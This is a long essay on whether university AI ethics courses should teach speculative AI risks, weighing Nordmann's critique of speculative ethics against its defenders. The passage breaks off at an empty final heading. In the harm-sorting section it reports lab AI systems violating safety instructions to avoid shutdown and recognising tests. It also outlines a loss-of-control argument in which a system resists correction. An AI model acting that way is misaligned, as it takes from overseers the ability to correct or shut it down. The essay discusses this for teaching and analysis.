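# Should ethics courses teach speculative risks from advanced AI?

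## Speculative risks, ethics courses and three senses of "legitimate"

University courses in AI ethics cover how people should build and use artificial intelligence, and who is responsible when it causes harm. Some of these harms are documented, but philosophers, computer scientists and degree planners disagree about whether the courses should also cover harms that nobody has yet seen, such as an AI system escaping human control or causing human extinction. These are usually called speculative risks. The disagreement is partly about how good the evidence is and how to use limited teaching hours. It also arises because people can mean quite different things when they ask whether the topic is "legitimate" in an ethics course.

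### Sorting harms by the evidence for them

A documented harm is a recorded harm that a deployed AI system has already caused. A police detective in Florence, Kentucky, used facial recognition software to look for a check-fraud suspect, and the match led to the 2024 arrest and jailing of the wrong man, Alain Vizcay Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge has since refused to dismiss his suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. A similar arrest in Florida was one of over a dozen linked to the technology in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

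Records like these establish that someone was harmed, but not how much the software was to blame. Osorio's complaint cites a department policy that treats a match only as an investigative lead, and it faults the detective for not verifying Osorio's identity. The journalist Lacsina reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that police acknowledged investigative errors in the case of Angela Lipps, another wrongly jailed suspect.

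A demonstrated tendency is behaviour seen in tests or small incidents that could cause serious harm at larger scale but has not yet done so. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists, reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It adds that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests harder to trust. The prediction of serious harm is an extrapolation from the behaviour researchers have observed.

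A projected harm depends on capabilities, deployment or conduct that nobody has yet observed. Loss of control is the standard example. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. From evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems then lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

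Governments have a coarser version of this sorting. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". Under these definitions, a laboratory test and a forecast can both count as hazards. That may be adequate for a reporting scheme, but it is less useful in a classroom, because students can ask how researchers set up a test and what else might explain the result, but can judge a forecast only by its reasoning.

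None of this ranks harms by severity. A projected harm could turn out to be mild, and some documented harms are fatal. The United Nations panel links chatbots that reinforce a user's beliefs regardless of accuracy to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

Items also change class as evidence comes in, and cyberattacks are the clearest case. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues also report that, outside such tests, criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations. This evidence comes partly from AI companies' own security analyses, and it is clearer about whether attackers use AI than about how much damage AI has added. Even so, a teacher who presents AI-assisted hacking as only a future risk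 is out of date.

AI-assisted biological attacks have moved less far from speculation. They are still a projected harm, but the grounds for projecting them have changed. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance on generative AI from the American standards agency, cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

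Job loss is harder to classify. The United Nations panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data showing near-zero effects on employment, hours or wages. If AI caused the American decline, job loss is a documented harm in the United States but a projected one in Denmark.

The label "speculative" is ambiguous for a related reason. NIST limited its list to risks with an existing evidence base and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, while leaving room for later updates. Yet the first risk on the list is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which NIST describes as something AI may enable in the future. In practice, NIST separated risks that researchers had studied from risks that they had not, regardless of whether the harm had already happened.

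People often use the word "speculative" to pass judgment on a claim as well. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", which makes two separate criticisms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the subject in academia, accepts the second and rejects the first. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he concedes that most of the danger to humanity's future may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" without rigorous probabilities, but argues that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. His logic is correct, but it does not show that the risk is large or that an ethics teacher should spend a week on it.

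### What people fear from advanced AI

The most familiar fear is misuse, in which people with bad intentions gain abilities they would otherwise lack. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system for designing therapeutic molecules. After researchers repurposed it, the system generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known weapon. Turning a candidate molecule into a weapon would take much more work, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold attackers back.

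Loss of control rests on a longer chain of reasoning, which Swoboda and colleagues set out step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. Whatever final goal the system ends up with, intermediate goals such as staying in operation and acquiring resources will help achieve it. A system that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly until it far outstrips its makers. When they notice that its goal is not the one they intended and try to correct it or switch it off, it resists, and by then it is capable enough to succeed. The laboratory findings about shutdown bear directly on the step about staying in operation but provide almost no evidence about runaway self-improvement. A lecture on loss of control would therefore combine different classes of evidence in a single argument, and the lecturer would need to tell students what evidence supports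 each step.

Concentration of power is also a mixed case. The concentration itself has been measured. By the United Nations panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. The panel also worries that this could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability, but that is a projection.

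Extinction is the limiting case. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition goes back to Bostrom, who distinguishes four kinds of existential risk. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, or reach it in an irremediably flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction, since most of the public argument is about that, and they complain that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that existential catastrophe can't simply be defined as extinction, because humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only from the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe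 is dying out early.

Whether a class on existential risk covers concentration of power depends on which definition the teacher uses. A permanent worldwide tyranny built on AI is an existential catastrophe in the wide sense but not in the narrow one.

Official bodies now use some of this language. When the United Nations panel published its findings, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). His statement does not estimate how likely such harm is. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two documents are not fully independent sources.

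The term "AI safety" covers more than speculative risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that throw a system off. The search ended in November 2023, so the proportions may have shifted, and it left out most informal work, where much of the writing on extreme risks appears. Still, the review shows that an engineering teacher can cover a good deal of AI safety without mentioning extinction.

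### Four places in the curriculum

The case for teaching speculative AI risks depends on the course. A professional ethics course that engineering students must pass to graduate usually covers codes of conduct, safety, liability and the duty to report problems, often through cases of failure. Its students will soon be approving systems that other people depend on, and many would not have chosen the course.

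An ethics module inside a technical course is far shorter. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a Harvard pilot in which advanced doctoral students in philosophy wrote and taught modules for fourteen computer science courses. Each module took one or two class sessions and came with an assignment. The machine learning module covered discrimination. Students compared theories of what makes discrimination wrong, applied them to an employer whose hiring results tracked applicants' race, then designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices. Grosz and colleagues found that modules worked best when they connected the technical material to ethical issues students already cared about, such as privacy. In most technical courses, that finding favours teaching about present harms. A course on AI agents might be an exception, since a system that works around its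 instructions is a technical problem there as well as an ethical one.

A philosophy seminar has the most room for speculative risks. A small group, mostly there by choice, can spend weeks on a few texts, and the teacher grades the quality of students' arguments rather than their conclusions. Multi-step arguments like the one about loss of control suit this format well because their weak points show up only when someone examines each step.

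A general AI literacy course takes students from any subject and covers what AI systems do, how to use them and when to distrust them. Few of these students can check a technical claim, so they depend heavily on the teacher to tell them how strong the evidence is. This makes it more harmful if the teacher overstates or understates it.

### What "legitimate" can mean

Someone who asks whether speculative risks are a legitimate topic may be asking only whether a teacher has permission to raise them. This standard is easy to meet, because academic freedom generally gives teachers wide latitude over material relevant to their subject, and relevance is easy to show here. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020), a survey chapter for a social science handbook, lists the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and escape human control, alongside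 privacy, manipulation and bias. Permission to raise a topic still doesn't cover presenting a forecast as something that has already happened, because that misinforms the class however relevant the topic is.

Whether the topic merits an elective or a seminar is a separate question. It would have to be a topic in ethics, with enough serious disagreement to justify a term's work. Müller offers a useful test, which is that a problem belongs to AI ethics only if people do not readily know what the right thing to do is. Whether it would be bad if AI killed everyone fails that test. Better candidates are how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, and how much a society should give up now to avoid a disaster of unknown probability. Whether the disaster is technically possible is mostly a question for other departments, though the ethical questions matter much less if it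 is not.

The hardest question is whether the topic merits required hours. Students cannot decline them, and each one takes time the teacher could have used for something else. Speculative risks therefore have to be a better use of the hour than the discrimination case or liability session they would replace, not just important or interesting.

This is why a person can consistently answer yes to one question and no to another, and why the answers change with the setting. In a two-session module, one session on extinction takes up half of the course's ethics teaching. An elective seminar could spend the whole term on it, because the students chose the topic. The kind of evidence matters too. An engineer who deploys AI agents may well encounter one that works around a restriction, so it is reasonable to spend required time on that tendency even if it isn't reasonable to spend any on forecasts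 of extinction. Students in an AI literacy course will hear claims about extinction whatever the syllabus contains, so an hour on how to distinguish recorded harms, test results and forecasts could serve them better than an hour on the forecast itself. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because one person is defending a seminar and another is attacking a requirement, while both talk about whether the topic is "legitimate".

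The remaining disagreement falls into three positions. Some would leave speculative risks out of ethics courses, for reasons like those the philosopher Alfred Nordmann has given against speculative ethics in general. Others would teach them as real possibilities that students should prepare for, at least within what the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Still others would teach them as claims to examine, giving students the forecasts, the evidence and the objections, and letting them decide.

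## The case against speculative ethics

The case against speculative ethics developed in a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the early 2000s, its enthusiasts promised indefinitely long lives, direct links between brains and machines, and cheap manufacture of almost anything. Ethicists argued over whether this would be good. Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, objected to both sides in *If and Then*. He thought the ethicists who condemned this future had been as quick as those who welcomed it to assume it would arrive.

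Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Ethicists discuss technologies that nobody has shown to be feasible as though they were on their way.
2. The supposed foresight behind these discussions rests on credulity, so nobody should take it seriously.
3. Ethical concern is scarce, and these discussions draw it away from developments that need it now.
4. People today have no standpoint from which to judge the radically altered humans under discussion.
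5. Ethicists should therefore drop such futures and examine what the promises demand of people in the present.

The points about credulity, scarcity and standpoint are independent of one another, and some apply to AI much more than others.

Nordmann accepts the ethical study of technology that already works. His example is deep-brain stimulation, which can relieve tremors and severe depression but also influences a patient's mood. He thinks it deserves ethicists' attention far more than machines that read thoughts.

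### From "if" to "then"

The foreshortened conditional is Nordmann's term for the slide from "if this became possible" to "we must deal with it now". His clearest example is life extension. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, said he saw no difference between saving a life through medicine and saving one by stopping a person from growing old.

The example starts from a conditional that Nordmann accepts: if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Someone can agree with this and still think the treatment will never exist. The condition is then dropped, and withholding the treatment is treated as murder. Because the research might produce the treatment, anyone who doubts the research is said to be complicit in the deaths. The doubter asked a factual question, whether the research could succeed within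 any relevant period, and received a moral accusation in reply.

Nordmann is right that this is a bad inference. A sounder argument for a present duty to address a remote possibility is that even a small chance of saving a great many lives can justify spending money. Anyone who makes this argument has to defend their estimate of the chance and compare the spending with other uses of the money, so a sceptic who questions the odds is helping with the calculation.

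The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the same inference about AI, almost word for word. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". AI might plausibly reduce some of the deaths he has in mind, such as those from car crashes. But he condemns every kind of slowing without asking which systems it would delay or whether some of them would kill people.

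A more careful version comes from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, since 170,000 people already die each day, and he compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, if it goes well, brings death rates down to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

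(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, and Bostrom states his assumptions openly, but the 97% limit mainly reflects the medical progress assumed in the 1,400-year figure. He also considers a gain of only 20 years. Replacing 1,400 with 60 in the same formula lowers the limit to about 33%, and with no gain the limit is zero.

Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy. Replying to critics in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the paper's moral stance, which counts only the interests of people now alive, is the correct one. One critic there still expected people to quote the paper as loose support for going faster. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present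 circumstances. Readers can therefore overlook an argument's conditions even when the author states them. A teacher who presents the 97% figure without the 1,400-year assumption behind it would make this more likely.

### Credulity, scarcity and standpoint

Nordmann supports the charge of credulity by collecting the ways in which writers make a remote future look close, such as extrapolation. According to the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop, paralysed patients could spell out words through a computer at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at a similar rate of progress, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes contain no defence or criticism of the assumption that progress would continue at a similar rate. Nordmann thinks readers accept such projections because they treat Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, as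 a law of technology in general.

He also objects on technical grounds that no existing trend leads from operating a device by concentration to transmitting a thought, since nobody has shown that thoughts are physical objects located in the brain. This objection is stronger against mind-reading than against faster spelling, which requires only better decoding of signals. Whether the forecast came true does not determine whether anyone had good grounds for it in 2006.

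Another method is to make all technology look alike. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature, which makes brain implants seem like more of the same. Nordmann answers that plumbing adapts the world to limited human bodies without removing their limits. He also complains that writers confuse what is physically possible (anything consistent with the laws of nature) with what is technically possible (anything people can build).

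These are good criticisms of particular arguments, but they don't show that every forecast rests on credulity. Nordmann would need to examine the case for each forecast separately, and so would a teacher who wants to use his objection against forecasts about AI.

The scarcity objection assumes that the supply of ethical concern is more or less fixed and that remote topics draw on the same supply as present ones. Both assumptions are close to true for a course timetable, but they may not hold in public debate, where a frightening forecast could also bring new people to the subject. Nordmann gives examples of neglected topics but no measurements, so the claim about public attention still needs empirical evidence.

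Nordmann also argues that there is no tenable standpoint for judging whether it would be good for technology to produce a new kind of human being. One could measure the new beings against a fixed human nature, but human nature has a history and may not be fixed. One could use present values, but the question assumes that those values will no longer apply. Deciding on behalf of future people what is good for them is paternalistic, and he finds declining to judge untenable too. Even a seemingly obvious improvement becomes unclear when he examines it closely, and he asks whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings might start beating one another up.

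This objection of Nordmann's is the least useful one against AI risk, because people don't have to adopt the values of a transformed species to judge that human extinction would be bad. The victims would be ordinary people with ordinary reasons to go on living. The same is true of most loss-of-control scenarios. The objection has more force against one part of Bostrom's wide definition of existential risk, the technologically mature but flawed future, because calling that future flawed requires deciding whose standards to apply.

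Even for human enhancement, Nordmann may be asking for too much. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) points out that children's minds change profoundly as they mature, and that nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. People evidently do judge some very large changes. The comparison is imperfect, since adults have already been through the change they are judging.

### Who has to prove what

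Bostrom and Ord are also the main target of Nordmann's charge about the burden of proof. They suspected that many people oppose raising human intelligence because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. To detect this bias, they proposed asking anyone who thinks raising intelligence would have bad consequences whether lowering it would be good. Most people will say no. They then have to explain why the present level happens to be the best one, since very few points on a continuous scale can be better than the points on either side. Bostrom and Ord allow that there may be a good answer. For instance, the drawbacks of the transition might outweigh the benefit, or evolution might already have found the best level.

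Nordmann thinks that Bostrom and Ord reverse the burden of proof. A person who wants society to act on global warming has to produce evidence of the threat, but Bostrom and Ord, he says, require people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future to prove that they are not biased. He compares this to creationists who demand absolute proof from evolutionary biologists and, when they don't get it, want schools to teach creationism as one more unproven theory.

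This is an unfair description of the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord suppose that a safe and affordable method already exists and ask only whether using it would be good, so the test doesn't challenge anyone who thinks the method will never work. But they conclude that the case for developing and using genetic enhancement is much stronger than people commonly realise, which goes further than their supposition allows. Nordmann's complaint is fair here, because people must decide whether to develop a method before they know it will be safe, and feasibility matters to that decision.

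Nordmann's second charge is about artificial intelligence. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could prove false. Nordmann first describes this as an inference from uncertainty to equal probability, but Bostrom did not draw that inference. He said that both assumptions lack support and concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines.

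Nordmann then restates the reasoning as "if we cannot be sure that something is impossible, we should take it seriously", which is closer to what Bostrom wrote. As a general rule this is far too permissive, because people cannot rule out most things they can imagine. A forecaster also needs some positive evidence, and Bostrom later supplied some. He cited a survey of AI experts in an interview with the Oxford Martin School, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. Their median view was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. Experts can be wrong about their own field, and a survey measures only opinion, but anyone who cites one has accepted the burden of proof.

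That burden of proof should depend on what the forecaster proposes. Banning a line of research requires much stronger evidence than discussing it in one class. Nordmann does not draw this distinction, so his argument is weaker against teaching than against policy.

### The people who make the promises

By 2009 Nordmann had a further complaint, about the effect of ethicists themselves. He made it in *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), written with Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Twente. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Nordmann and Rip counted the work published since, including a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. They thought most of it was too futuristic. Ethicists were worrying about devices that read thoughts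 while mostly ignoring remote monitoring of patients, which seemed likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

Critics of speculative ethics argue that when ethicists discuss the implications of a promised technology, they make the promise more credible. This helps explain why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical reflection on it. Warnings could have the same effect. A warning that a company's product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, and investors may notice the power more than the danger.

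Nordmann and Rip give no measurements of this effect, and even a large effect would not show whether a given forecast is true, since promoters can also benefit from a correct warning. The effect is still a concern for teaching, because students may reasonably infer from a topic's place on the syllabus that an expert takes it seriously, whatever the lecturer says about the evidence.

Nordmann and Rip also complained in their paper that there were few incentives and hardly any institutions for checking claims about nanotechnology, so anyone could add to the promises and fears without being held to account. They wanted ethicists to discuss the quality of promises, and to ask about particular technologies instead of "nanotechnology" as a whole, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different problems. In *Against nanoethics*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist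 Richard Jones reports more specific checks that Nordmann had proposed. Historians and statisticians would assess the futurist Ray Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth, an academy would report on whether molecular manufacturing is possible, and scientists would say publicly which physically possible things are technically feasible.

These checks take time and expertise, and the people doing them would have to study the predictions closely, which would use some of the attention Nordmann wants to save. The need for such checks is also a reason not to leave predictions out of a course, since students who never examine one get no practice at telling a well-supported prediction from a poor one.

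Nordmann and Rip report the standard reply, associated with the philosopher Rebecca Roache among others, that people should start reflecting on profound changes as early as possible. Some who give this reply hold that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores the other ethical work people could have done in the same time. They are right to count that lost work, but their two main examples, brain implants and medical diagnosis, are too few to show that losing it is worse than being unprepared.

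### Asking why anyone should accept the promise

Nordmann (2008), in *No Future for Nanotechnology*, starts from the claim that a new technology will change everything. He reads this claim as a threat that people had better prepare themselves, and he finds it odd that governments then pay ethicists to explore how much choice remains in a future that seems inevitable.

In the 2007 paper, Nordmann proposes replacing the question "what will the future bring?" with "why should we now accept this promise?" Ethicists would then ask how credible the promise is, what criticism of present life it implies, and whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledge. They can answer using the values they have now. Some of the questions concern the research itself, such as who decides how to distribute the funds and whether scientists are exaggerating to get them. Nordmann later extended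 his doubts to attempts to anticipate the future in general.

One of Nordmann's own examples shows how this would work for AI. Some futurists, including Ian Pearson, had proposed that criminal law should hold machines responsible if they become increasingly able to act for themselves. Under Nordmann's approach, a class would ask why anyone wants such a law now and who would benefit if blame moved from a company to its product. That discussion is probably better suited to a professional ethics course than drafting a criminal code for machines, because the students may soon work for such a company.

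Nordmann's question does not fully replace forecasting. One reason to refuse a promised technology is that it might do great harm, and nobody can weigh that reason without some view of how likely the harm is. Students who ask why they should accept the promise of superintelligence will soon be asking what superintelligence would do. Nordmann's question rightly makes the forecast one claim that needs support, but students still have to discuss it.

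### Global warming as a test case

Nordmann's remarks on global warming contain most of a test for deciding which future harms deserve attention, though he never writes one out. The claim "If warming continues, the Netherlands will soon be under water" is also conditional, but Nordmann finds it unobjectionable because it led people to ask whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and whether they could stop it. These questions concern the present and the past. Proponents of life extension skip the equivalent questions and go straight to the ethics of immortality.

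This contrast suggests when a future harm merits discussion. There must be good evidence that the process behind it is already under way. That process must be able to lead to the harm within known technical limits and without an entirely new capability or a dramatic breakthrough in basic science. Discussion should concentrate on causes that people can act on now.

Nordmann also remarks that nobody was calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water. If he meant to rule out such reflection, that is too strict. Coastal planners have to work out how people will live with higher seas, and this is sensible once they have established that the seas are rising. It is better to require only that the causes be considered first.

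The United Nations panel's finding that existing AI systems violated safety instructions in laboratories in order to avoid being shut down is evidence of a demonstrated tendency. A system that evades a shutdown command could do harm without any scientific breakthrough, if someone gave it control of something important. People can also act on the causes, because developers decide how to train a system and customers decide what to let it control. The weak point is that behaviour in a constructed test may not predict behaviour in ordinary use, but this is a question about present systems, which is what Nordmann recommends investigating. The tendency therefore passes, although a lecture that moved straight from the shutdown tests to how people should live under the rule of machines would fail.

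Extinction through superintelligence is a projected harm with much weaker support than global warming. Part of the process is under way, since AI systems are becoming more capable, but the later steps of the loss-of-control argument require a system far beyond present ones. Bostrom himself wrote in 2026 that nobody was yet in a position to launch full artificial general intelligence (AGI). No one has an equivalent of the physical models in which, as Nordmann puts it, warming appears as a natural consequence of conditions that humans created.

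Whether the forecast of extinction passes Nordmann's test depends on how one describes superintelligence. The forecast looks somewhat like the one about warming if superintelligence is an extension of what AI systems already do, but more like the one about immortality if it needs a breakthrough that nobody can yet specify. Nordmann's papers cannot show which description is right, and extrapolating from a rising curve won't satisfy him, since he objected to the same move in the case of brain implants. By his test, the forecast is not yet a suitable premise for ethical debate, though new evidence about how capabilities develop could change that.

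Nordmann would still let people discuss superintelligence if they treat it as a vision with effects in the present. He holds that critics may question any vision used to justify research that is being funded now, however improbable the vision is. Haggstrom writes of an "ongoing race towards superintelligence" in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone. Where companies spend money on such a goal, a class can examine the goal, the spending and whether everyone else has consented, without assuming that the companies will succeed. Funding does not make a vision more plausible, but it does mean that the vision already has effects to examine.

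### From a critique of research to a rule for teaching

Nordmann was writing about research and public debate, so anyone who uses his work to argue for keeping speculative risks off an ethics syllabus has to add several premises.

Critics of teaching speculative cases have to assume that a class presents them as forecasts, which often isn't true. Nordmann points out that philosophers have always used improbable scenarios, such as Descartes's demon who deceives people about everything they perceive, and have learned from them without believing them. He doesn't object to using enhancement or immortality in this way, and he and Rip agree that ethics requires some speculation.

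Bostrom and Ord provide a good classroom case of this kind. A chemical contaminates the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were at the start. Should they poison the water again to keep things as they are? Students can learn a lot from this case about their attitude to change without forming any opinion about gene therapy. In an AI version, they might consider whether citizens would have reason to refuse a machine that governed better than any elected parliament. The teacher would start teaching foresight by adding that students will face this choice, or that they should plan their careers around it.

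Someone defending exclusion also has to assume that the class time has a better use. This is quite plausible in a required engineering course, and it may be enough by itself to justify exclusion, even for a lecturer who takes forecasts of extinction seriously. It is much less plausible in an elective seminar.

The argument also assumes that students leave a class on loss of control over AI more convinced than the evidence warrants, even when the teacher has been careful. If they do, Nordmann and Rip's worry about credibility is a real objection to teaching the subject. Students may react this way, but the paper is about public promises and contains no evidence from classrooms.

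## The case for teaching about future harms

Several defenders of speculative ethics agree with Nordmann that many forecasts are bad. They reject his conclusion that ethicists should drop remote futures, though they dispute different steps in his argument. Like him, they were writing mostly about research, so a teacher has to adapt their arguments to justify teaching speculative ethics.

### Value at stake

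Rebecca Roache responded to Nordmann's 2007 paper in 2008, calling the issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which is not necessarily what is nearest or most likely. If an outcome is bad enough, preparing for it can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to happen. She argues that a ban on overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

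Roache can accept that ethical concern is scarce. Scarcity even supports her case, since people should use a scarce resource where it does the most good. But she rejects the assumption in Nordmann's scarcity premise that developments already under way most deserve this concern. She also suspects that the problem he raises about standpoint doesn't exist, though she doesn't argue the point.

She also notes that people's estimates of likelihood depend partly on whether they would welcome the outcome and whether the activity behind it feels familiar or controllable. A teacher who includes only scenarios that seem likely may therefore be choosing them partly by personal preference.

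But applying Roache's standard still requires judging likelihood, because the value of preparing for a harm depends on the chance that it will happen and on whether the preparation works. A lecture on extinction is worth only the difference it makes to what students later do, which for most of them is probably tiny. An hour on liability protects against smaller harms, but students may use it in their first job. Roache's argument is relevant to how required hours are spent, but it doesn't show that speculative AI risks would be the best use of them.

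In a more recent proposal, severity is one consideration but does not decide everything. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, argues that the right ethical method depends on a technology's maturity, which she measures on NASA's nine-level scale. At levels 1 to 3, which end with a proof of concept, she recommends studying the visions and assumptions behind a technology, because nobody knows enough to study its effects. At levels 4 to 6 the consequences become worth studying too, and at levels 7 to 9 they should become the main focus.

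De Jong makes an exception when the stakes are catastrophic. Large quantum computers might break the encryption that protects today's communications, so she thinks ethicists can reasonably study that outcome now, even though quantum computing is still at the bottom of the scale. She still requires some indication that the technology is feasible.

On this scheme, a class could study the consequences of AI agents that companies already sell. Superintelligence would be at the bottom of the scale, and a class would mostly study who is promising or predicting it and what they assume. A teacher who wanted to discuss its consequences too could point to the stakes, but would also need evidence that superintelligence is feasible. This seems a fair way to combine Roache's point about severity with Nordmann's about credulity.

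### Imagined cases and neglected questions

Diane Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, argued that speculating about futuristic scenarios can improve people's understanding of present problems. She was replying to Nordmann and Rip, who assumed that time spent on such scenarios is time lost to those problems. She drew on the history of environmental ethics and looked mainly at computing. She argued that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise ignore and suggest new ways to frame an issue. Perhaps most importantly, it lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

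A good example from bioethics is the artificial placenta, which would gestate a fetus outside the body. No existing device can replace pregnancy, but *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (Johnson and Romanis, 2023) describes what scholars have learned by imagining one in today's hospitals. In one scenario, white women choose which risks to accept in becoming parents, while Black women are coerced into using the device. The scenario exaggerates an inequality that already exists in pregnancy care, which makes that inequality harder to overlook.

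A class could do something similar with AI by imagining a very capable AI agent that negotiates rents for today's landlords. Students would soon ask whether tenants could afford an equally good agent, and then whether tenants can afford good advice now. Students can do the exercise without believing that such an agent is coming.

The same literature shows how speculation can rest on an unstated value judgment. Some writers have presented the artificial placenta as a compromise over abortion, since the pregnancy would end and the fetus would live. Romanis and a co-author objected that this treats abortion as a problem to be solved, when it could equally be treated as healthcare. For this reason, Johnson and Romanis ask authors to state the values they take for granted, explain what is and isn't possible, and avoid suggesting that a technology is inevitable. These would be sensible rules for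 a lecturer on AI.

However, they mainly object to the pressure on bioethicists to produce "translational" work, which changes policy or clinical practice. They cite research finding that work with economic, social or policy effects can be worth six or seven times as much money to a university as research outputs. They argue that a uniform standard of impact could squeeze out speculative work, including work that clarifies a principle or prepares for later practical research. They also defend speculation with no practical use in view, as long as it contains a question about what someone ought to do.

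One of Johnson and Romanis's examples is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine of 1974, an imaginary device that would give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. They say it prepared the way for current questions about how much time to spend online. That overstates its importance, because people could have asked those questions without reading Nozick. Still, the example shows that an impossible case can help people think about an ordinary choice.

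Johnson and Romanis therefore reject immediate usefulness as the right measure of all ethical work. Their position supports allowing teachers to cover speculative risks, and it supports offering electives and seminars on them. It gives little support for spending required hours on them in a professional ethics course, because such a course prepares people for practice and its planners have good reason to ask what students will use. Michelfelder's argument can support a required session if the imagined case helps students understand something they will meet at work.

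In the dissertation *Lessons for the Future?*, Schick (2014) separates regulatory bioethics, which helps to make rules, from "prophetic" bioethics, which reflects more broadly, and assigns speculation to the second kind. Schick also argues that ethicists often examine a possible future when they should examine the expectations shaping research now. By this reasoning, a seminar on life with superintelligence would be acceptable as reflection, but asking students to draft regulations for it would be a mistake.

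The division between speculation and rule-making is probably too strict for AI. In 2025, developers added safeguards because tests could not rule out that their models could give meaningful help with biological weapons. They were making rules about a projected harm. A course that prepares people for such work has to connect speculation and rule-making at some point.

### Collingridge's dilemma

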